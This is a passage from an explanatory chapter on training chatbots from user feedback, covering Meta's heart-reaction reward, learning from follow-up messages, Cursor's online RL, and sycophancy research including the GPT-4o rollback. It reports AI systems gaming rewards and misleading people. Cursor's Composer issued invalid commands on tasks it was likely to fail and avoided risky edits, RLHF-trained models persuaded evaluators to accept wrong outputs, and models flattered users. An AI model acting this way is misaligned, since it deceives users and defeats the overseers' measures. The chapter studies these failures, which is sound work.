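Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of answers receive one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* chose hearts after comparing how different signals correlated with new users still being active 8 to 14 days after their first visit, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts they sent on the first day. Hearts had the strongest positive correlation, thumbs-up a weaker one, and thumbs-down a negative one. This suggests that people who give hearts like the product, but it doesn't show that a model that receives more hearts would bring more people back.

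The team then built a reward model from a million examples. Each contained an answer, the prompt, up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and a label of 1 if the answer had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. At the natural rate, only about a thousand examples would have had hearts, so the team raised their share to 10%. Starting from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, they trained a classifier to estimate the probability of a heart, using this loss on each answer:

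loss = −log P if the answer received a heart, and −log(1 − P) if it didn't

The formula counts a missing heart as evidence against an answer. The tenant who copied the second email and left was satisfied, but training would still lower the predicted probability of a heart for similar emails. This matters because satisfied users don't give hearts equally often in every kind of conversation. Hearts cluster in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, so the classifier could score well partly by recognising the kind of conversation.

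The team also tested whether labels on single answers teach less than preference pairs. They took a public dataset of pairs from Anthropic, kept one answer from each pair at random, and trained on those answers. Accuracy at ranking pairs fell by only 3%. But the random choice made the label independent of the type of conversation, which isn't true of hearts from real users.

A better test compared ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts. The classifier scored each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and the team compared its average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. The mix of conversations can't explain this result, since every version answered the same prompts. Meta could therefore use the classifier to predict before release whether a new model would draw more hearts. Ten models is a small sample, though,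 and the team warns that slower signals such as user retention are much harder to predict.

Training a model safely to earn hearts is harder than predicting them. In the main experiment, the team retuned a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters using three reward models. Two were based on reviewers' labels, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (0.3). The third was the heart classifier, weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model generated four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Even at the highest heart weight, reviewers' labels counted for more than users' reactions.

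| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in live hearts (95% interval) | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers on test prompts | False refusals on test prompts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

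The live results come from an A/B test in which each group of users sent at least a million prompts. At a base rate of 0.1%, a 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The intervals are calculated as if prompts were independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger. This matters most for the moderate version, whose interval nearly reaches zero.

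### What the extra hearts cost

The Meta team reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because a reward model trained on pairs has no natural zero. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the average scores gives a better idea of the size. It implies that reviewers would choose the baseline's answer over the moderate version's about 52% of the time, which is a small loss, and over the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

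Both retuned versions gave unsafe answers slightly more often. The team had expected this, since users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, and the classifier had learned to give refusals lower scores. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to limit unsafe answers, and this mostly worked.

A stranger side effect was that the model learned to say goodbye too often. People often give a heart as they close a pleasant chat, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version signed off with phrases like "bye, sending love!" and, when a user typed gibberish, said goodbye several turns in a row. Both retuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is a mild form of over-optimization, and the best remedy the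 team found was to reduce the weight on hearts.

Optimizing for hearts mostly changed the model's tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the team thought it was probably useful only for tone and style. It would not have penalized the answer about the tenant's 14-day law. Warmth that users reward can also become flattery, which is why OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025. The Meta engineers who retune the company's AI characters later decided against optimizing user signals directly.

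### Learning from the next message

A user's next message may explain what was wrong with an answer, while a heart records only that someone liked it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train directly on such messages in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, without a reward model, preference pairs or rewritten answers. They observe that a model can usually improve an answer after reading the user's complaint. Their method, a form of self-distillation, trains the model to respond the way it would have if it had already seen the complaint.

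The log supplies a conversation x, an answer y and the user's next message o. The model goes through the old answer twice, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On the first pass it sees only the conversation and computes how probable each token was. On the second it also sees the user's next message, introduced as a future message that should guide the answer. The learning signal for token i is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

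A_i = log P(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log P(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

Training makes a token more likely where A is positive and less likely where it is negative.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.5, but gives it 0.05 when the objection is included in its context. The signal for the comma is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. The probability of "YES" itself should hardly fall, because the objection gives no reason to change it. Training can therefore discourage the extra words without discouraging the correct one, whereas a thumbs-down would count against the whole answer.

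The method also handles messages that contain no feedback. When a user received an email draft and then asked for 27 × 4, the signal was close to zero throughout the draft. When a user asked for a more formal rewrite, informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative values. The objection about YES or NO repeats an instruction already in the prompt, so training on it helps anyone who gives that instruction. A request for formality, however, may reveal only one person's taste, and training on it makes the model more formal with people who never asked for that.

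Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. They assume that users choose their next message according to how rewarding it is to them, and that the model takes account of that message as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. Under these assumptions, which they describe as idealized, the signal for a whole answer, averaged over possible next messages, equals the user's hidden reward minus a correction term. Because the correction term also depends on the answer, increasing the signal isn't quite the same as increasing the reward.

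The main experiment used WildChat conversations filtered for signs of feedback. Removing those without a follow-up left 14,000 conversations, containing about 50,000 exchanges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, so the models in training learned from complaints about other models' answers. The table gives each score before and after retuning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | Arena-Hard, math and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | IFEval, following exact instructions | MMLU-Pro, knowledge |
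|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most scores rose. Qwen3-4B made the biggest gain in the table, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but its improvement on general requests came with the one clear loss, on math and coding.

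AlpacaEval and both parts of Arena-Hard use language models instead of people to judge answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4.1 judged Arena-Hard. IFEval and MMLU-Pro don't need a judge, because a program can check whether an answer followed an instruction or matched the known solution. Changes on those two tests ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.3. The method therefore seems to do some good and little harm, but the large gains were on the tests judged by language models, and no users took part in the evaluation.

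Choosing conversations that contained user feedback helped. When the researchers retuned Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, it gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval rather than 2.6, and its math and coding score fell 0.6 points below the original model's. To check that the models weren't simply copying the logged answers, the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to copy them. It did much worse, and its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9.

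Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to a single person, using another language model to play that person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, the retuned Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. After 200 exchanges, it won over 95%. The model playing the user also judged these comparisons. Real people comment less often and less consistently than this simulated user, which was instructed to comment only on its assigned preferences.

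### Complaints as preference pairs

An older approach turns complaints into the preference pairs that DPO needs. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 search nearly 149,000 WildChat conversations for listed signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and of dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise. GPT-4 then summarised what each user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to fit. The new answer became the preferred half of a pair, and the answer that had drawn the complaint became the rejected half. In a second version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both answers. The full dataset contains 20,281 examples.

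Shi and colleagues trained Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, on pairs built from users' complaints, with answers written by GPT-4, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. Training it instead on pairs that GPT-4 had written and ranked for ordinary prompts, with no user feedback, raised the win rate to 32.5%, so users' complaints account for at most 2.4 points of the gain. Across three models and two ways of writing the answers, the pairs built from complaints did better in five of six such comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

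The researchers also tested on 540 prompts from users whose conversations they had kept out of training. With GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama 3 model trained on complaints beat one trained without them 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time. The win rate rose to 50.8% when GPT-4 was given a summary of what each user had wanted. GPT-4 had also written those summaries and the preferred answers.

Jin and colleagues found a similar split between the effects of rewriting and feedback. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters revise its unsatisfactory answers using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the revisions. They used OpenAI's o3 to simulate how each user would rate the model's answers against ChatGPT's. The original model's answers won 32.5% of these comparisons. This rose to 46.3% after training on answers rewritten without feedback, and to 52.0% after training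 on answers rewritten with it. Rewriting alone accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain.

In a second method, Jin and colleagues summarised each user's history as a short "persona" and gave it to a reward model to use when scoring answers. Ten people compared answers from the retuned models with the original model's and preferred the new ones 73% to 74% of the time. This is better evidence than judgments from an LLM, but these people were judging answers to other people's requests, just like the reviewers whose judgment the method is meant to replace.

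The feedback also needed heavy filtering. When Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard poor examples, training on revisions raised the score on their user evaluation by 23.4 points, compared with only 2.5 points without the filter. The paper also reports that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but this is little evidence about real users, because that experiment used simulated users to point out wrong steps in math solutions, which human annotators had already identified in an existing dataset.

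### Choosing which reaction to reward

Companies can also use reactions that people don't intend as feedback. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several such reactions using 3.1 million messages from Meta's BlenderBot. They trained a separate classifier to predict each reaction, had BlenderBot write 20 possible replies, and picked the reply each classifier scored highest. Crowdworkers then compared these replies with BlenderBot's usual ones.

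Choosing replies likely to get any response brought no improvement, with 32% wins and 33% losses. Choosing replies likely to get a response of at least 20 words brought 43% wins and 31% losses, and choosing those likely to get a joyful response brought 36.5% wins and 27% losses. An LLM judge rated 17% of the usual replies as controversial, compared with 24.5% when the aim was any response and 8.5% when the aim was a joyful one. Annoying people can keep them typing. The models are old and crowdworkers judged only 100 or 200 comparisons for each signal, but the finding is still relevant to engagement measures, including the ten-minute reply signal that Meta later kept for its AI characters.

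Programmers give a more practical kind of reaction, because they either keep the code a model suggests or don't. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that proposes the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. According to the company's own account, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, it retrains the model on these decisions and can release a new version and collect fresh data within two hours. The post illustrates the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

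0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if programmers were working as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total. The model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. This helps programmers who are trying to concentrate, but it isn't evidence that the suggested code improved.

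Acceptance is a better signal than a heart in one respect, because programmers accept or reject nearly every suggestion they see. But GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many characters programmers accept and then keep.

Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing new versions as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Composer also became 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the drop in complaints.

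Composer also found ways around the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers began treating invalid commands as failures, and changed the reward when they saw the rate of edits falling. They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, and that raising a reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want, but in both of these cases it did not.

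### Who reacts and who stays silent

Hearts come from pleased people at the end of friendly conversations, while written feedback comes mostly from people who want something changed. Jin and colleagues counted only 1.25% of WildChat messages as praise, and *WildReward* (2026) put the share at 1% in a sample of 10,000 follow-ups. Shi and colleagues searched WildChat and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations, satisfaction in 5,447, and neither in about 87% of the total.

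Suppose 5% of people who ask for an email think the result is too long, and the other 95% are content and say nothing. The log will contain requests for shorter emails and hardly any messages supporting the current length. A model retuned on those requests will write shorter emails for everyone, including the 95%. Training on hearts has the opposite weakness, because hearts show what pleased satisfied users and give little information about the others.

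Users also sometimes complain about correct answers. *WildReward* describes users who respond negatively when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Shi and colleagues worry about users who ask for "unfiltered" answers. They added an instruction that preferred answers should be safe, but say this isn't foolproof. Self-distillation has the same problem, because it learns from manipulative messages in the same way as from honest ones.

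Learning from many people also helps. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 users and another on a similar amount of data from just ten, and the first did better. A company that trains on whatever feedback arrives may be learning mostly from a few enthusiasts without realising it.

When users rate some topics more often than others, statisticians can partly correct the average by weighting the feedback by topic. Morandi and Viswanathan use a program to group conversations by meaning, estimate quality within each group, and weight each estimate by the group's share of real traffic. Suppose companionship makes up 20% of conversations but half of all ratings, and 90% of its ratings are positive, compared with 60% for practical tasks. The raw average is 75%, but weighting by traffic gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%.

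This corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for annoyed people being more likely to rate than contented ones within the same topic. The full method therefore also needs outside knowledge of how people use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A company could weight its training examples in the same way, but weighting can't show what users who didn't rate wanted.

In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) describe another difficulty, which they call the signal-or-noise dilemma. A model can assess fairly well whether a user's feedback makes sense if it is close to what the model would have predicted. Surprising feedback may contain information the model lacks, or the user may be wrong, careless or joking, and the model has no reliable way to tell which.

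Their system has the model predict what a good answer requires before it sees the feedback, then measures how far the prediction differs from the feedback. If the gap is small, the system trains an add-on that answers such requests directly. If the gap is large, or if the first add-on fails a test, it trains only a critic, which suggests revisions to the model's draft. This precaution is sensible, but it puts the tightest limits on the feedback the model was least able to predict. A company should most want to learn from that feedback if the strongest reason to listen to users is that they know things nobody else does.

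## The case against treating preference as the goal

Users know what they wanted, and a company can tell reviewers what to look for, but neither users nor reviewers can reward something they don't notice. The tenant who liked an email citing a 14-day law, for example, never checked whether the law existed. Critics of preference as a goal argue that training on many such judgments pushes a model in a predictable direction.

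A rating reflects quality, appeal and error. Quality here means what the judge can detect, such as whether an email is short. Appeal is anything that makes an answer more welcome without making it better, such as flattery, confidence or agreement. Error comes from misread sentences and misclicks. Error mostly averages out over thousands of labels, but people tend to like the same things, so the reward model learns appeal along with detectable quality, and training increases both.

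The argument fails if judges can easily see quality, because they will mark down an answer that is pleasant but bad. Suppose a model writes a hundred emails for a tenant to send to Mr Okafor, half citing a real law and half an invented one, and the reviewer looks nothing up. If both kinds of email sound equally confident, training will make the emails more confident but leave the share of invented laws roughly unchanged. If the emails with invented laws sound more confident, that share will rise. This second case is plausible because an invented law can fit the tenant's needs exactly. The argument therefore predicts that training will make answers more appealing wherever quality is hard to check, but will make them worse only where the appealing answer and the good answer tend to differ.

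### When training increases agreement

Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is the best-studied conflict of this kind. Suppose the tenant asks, "The law gives him 14 days, so he's already broken it, hasn't he?" and the law says no such thing. The model can agree or correct the tenant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes agreement more common. If the old model agrees in a share p of its answers, then in the ideal solution to the RLHF objective

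new share agreeing = p × W(agree) / (p × W(agree) + (1 − p) × W(correct))

where W is the average of e^(r/β) over the old model's answers of each kind, r is the reward and β is the penalty for drifting from the old model. Agreement rises exactly when W(agree) is larger than W(correct).

Because training weights each answer by an exponential of its reward, a few very high rewards can outweigh a better average. Suppose the old model agrees with users' mistakes half the time and corrects them the other half. Every correction has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% have a reward of 0, and the other 10% are unusually charming and have a reward of 4. Corrections therefore have a higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.4. With light training (β = 10), agreement falls to 49%. With heavier training (β = 1), it rises to 70%, because the model has learned to write the charming answers. A company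 that tested only a lightly trained version would conclude that its reward discourages sycophancy.

Preference training changes a model's behavior less when the model already strongly favors one response. If the old model had agreed only 2% of the time, the same rewards and the heavier training would raise agreement to just under 5%.

Judges' knowledge affects training through their labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction affect the gap between the two kinds of answer, and with light training the effect depends on the average log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose that in nine such comparisons 55% of judges prefer the agreeing answer, and that in a tenth the correction quotes the actual statute and 95% prefer the correction. The log-odds are +0.20 nine times and −2.94 once, which averages −0.11, so training would reduce agreement. Judges' strong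 preference for a correction when they are certain of the facts can therefore outweigh a mild, more frequent preference for agreement. This assumes that their choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that didn't, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they sampled several ordinary answers and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others.

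So the same reward model can make a chatbot more honest on most questions and less honest on a large minority. The experiment doesn't measure how often either happens in real use. People may rarely state false beliefs, or they may state them mostly on the subjects where reward models are weakest.

### What the labels contain

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and all five gave way to mistaken users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

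The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's reviewers. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and estimated how much each feature affected the reviewer's choice. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

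Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained partly on these labels, had mixed effects on sycophancy. In one test, the user asked for comments on a poem but credited it to the wrong poet. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to repeat the mistake, but reinforcement learning made it more likely to do so. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels can't be its only source.

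Sharma and colleagues also tested what judges do when they lack the facts. For each of 266 misconceptions, they paired a persuasive answer that agreed with it and a truthful answer that explained the error. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, usually chose the truthful answer, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. When the truthful answer corrected the user without an explanation, the reward model chose the sycophantic one 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. This was a stress test, because the researchers had picked the sycophantic answers from 4,096 attempts. The results still suggest that a correction needs an explanation to be preferred over a persuasive sycophantic answer.

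Agreement with a user is often deserved, so counting all of it as sycophancy exaggerates the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge how far each answer in three public collections of human choices agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

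| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, people preferred agreement more strongly when the user had a valid factual point than they did overall, which weakens the simple explanation that people reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured agreement even more strongly when the user's moral judgment was mistaken. And even where users were mostly correct and preferring agreement was sound, a reward model could learn to favour agreement whether or not the user is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the labels, so they can't say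 whether this happens.

The Arena result is relevant to whether users or independent reviewers should rate answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, since anyone who holds a false belief will find agreement with it convincing. Arena visitors rate answers to their own prompts, and the figure for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. The overall figures don't, because Anthropic's crowdworkers leaned towards agreement slightly more than Arena's visitors did. The three collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so a proper test would have users and independent reviewers rate the same answers.

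### Persuading people who can't check

A good argument for a wrong answer can be harder to resist than flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer. They then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per story question, and ten students had ten minutes per program. They paid both groups more for correct judgments.

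| Task | Source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions | model of earlier judgments of such arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The arguments became more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. The programs passed the few tests that evaluators thought to write but still failed others.

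These numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could score only how an answer sounded, and the model being trained couldn't learn to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the full stories and a newer model. In the version that used Arena votes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

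They didn't repeat the human study or re-run the other two versions, so they haven't shown whether the repaired model would still mislead people. When they restored the cuts and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so a lack of information doesn't always make a model worse. In the programming experiment, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that evaluators struggled with.

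The original study is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary retuning misleads people, though it is better evidence of what can happen when nothing in the training loop has access to the facts. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only truly correct outputs, correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased far less than with the original rewards. A company that retunes on reviewers' choices about long documents should check whether the reviewers and the reward model had access to those documents.

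### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update is the best-known case from a widely used product. The company released it over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, but OpenAI was more worried that it also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already used several reward signals to train its models, and it believes the changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

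OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each reward signal, but invented ones show how a modest shift could have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 higher on thumbs ratings. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and thumbs ratings have 10%, the flattering answer scores 0.25 lower overall (0.9 × −0.5 + 0.1 × 2). If the split is 70% to 30%, it scores 0.25 higher, so training now favors the flattering answer even though its score on each signal is the same.

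The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had no test for it in its release process. The company launched the model despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

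By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The company then changed its launch rules so that behavioral problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can block a release even when they are hard to measure and the A/B test looks good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

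The episode shows that a model can do well on a company's preference measures and still have to be withdrawn within days. The cause is much less clear, because OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and hasn't published an experiment that removes one change at a time. The thumbs reward may have been decisive, or it may have mattered only in combination with the other changes. OpenAI also noted that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. It didn't say what the primary signal consisted of, so we can't tell from this case whether reviewers' labels would have prevented the problem. User feedback probably helped cause the problem, but it also helped expose it, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend when it recognized its mistake.

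In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people came to dislike flattery over time, but if they kept coming back for it, measuring satisfaction over a longer period would still reward it.

### What people prefer when they ask for advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that users will punish flattery. The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

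The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants described a real conflict from their past to a chatbot and discussed it over eight rounds. Some talked to a model that endorsed their actions and others to one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the answers about half a point higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

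A company choosing between these two models by user ratings would have picked the one that endorsed everybody. It would probably have made the same choice based on retention, although Cheng and colleagues measured only whether people intended to use the model again after a single conversation.

The other two experiments used invented scenarios based on Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Making the answers warmer or more neutral in style didn't significantly change their effect on people's judgments. Participants who were told the advice came from an AI thought less of it than those who were told it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much. Participants often called the agreeable answers "objective" or "fair", even though those answers were less likely to consider the other person's point of view.

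The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so the higher ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. All the participants were in the United States, and people in other cultures may react differently. Even so, the study measures how an answer affected the person who liked it, which preference data alone cannot do.

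Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in actual use. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier built on Claude checked these for sycophancy, such as giving in when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved, and found it in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

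The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. Methods that learn from users' complaints would treat much of that pushback as a correction.

Anthropic's 9% isn't comparable to the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, because Anthropic included all requests for guidance, whereas the Reddit posts were chosen so that agreement would be wrong. Users' ratings can't replace either measure. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on an earlier Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations, which found rare cases where Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people at first rated the conversations positively.

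### Training against sycophancy

Defenders of preference data reply that judges reward flattery only when nobody has told them to look for it. InstructGPT's reviewers, after all, could spot made-up information when OpenAI asked them about it directly. Similarly, when Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers, a reward model picked less sycophantic responses than it did without that exchange.

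Anthropic has used comparisons in this way to train newer models. Its researchers identified the kinds of pushback that made Claude give in and created artificial conversations about relationships that included them. The model in training wrote two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles. In later tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was less often sycophantic on other subjects too. Anthropic says it can't attribute the gain to this training, because much else changed between the two models. The tests also reused conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which gives a new model some advantage through regression to the mean.

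OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the system card, it scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward during training. The company reported that, on prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. It also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction, as one would expect if some of that satisfaction came from flattery. The October 2025 update that clinicians helped shape further reduced undesired answers about emotional reliance.

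Training on judgments does not inevitably produce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from several companies, released over about two years, and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 48%. Newer models still have the problem, however. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, all 14 models, including GPT-5.2, became more likely to agree inappropriately, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were artificial, so these figures measure how sensitive each model is to such a profile rather than how often users encounter the problem.

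The wording of the instructions matters too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for supportiveness penalized answers that challenged the user's position. They then chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble and used such rules to train a small Llama model. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers when the rules emphasized a value, compared with 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite. The difference is modest, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew as training went on. A company that asks its reviewers to reward empathy could also end up rewarding inappropriate agreement.

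Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, where heavier training raised agreement from 50% to 70%, a penalty of 0.85 would bring it back to exactly 50%. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping sycophancy from rising, but they haven't tested it in training. The penalty also depends on a program that can recognize both the false belief and the agreement. People often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and a model trained hard against such a program may learn to agree in ways the program misses.

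None of these remedies would have caught the error in the tenant's first email. The model cited a 14-day law that the tenant hadn't mentioned, so it wasn't agreeing with the tenant, and a reviewer looking for sycophancy could have approved the email.

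## Whether low-rated answers can become good training data

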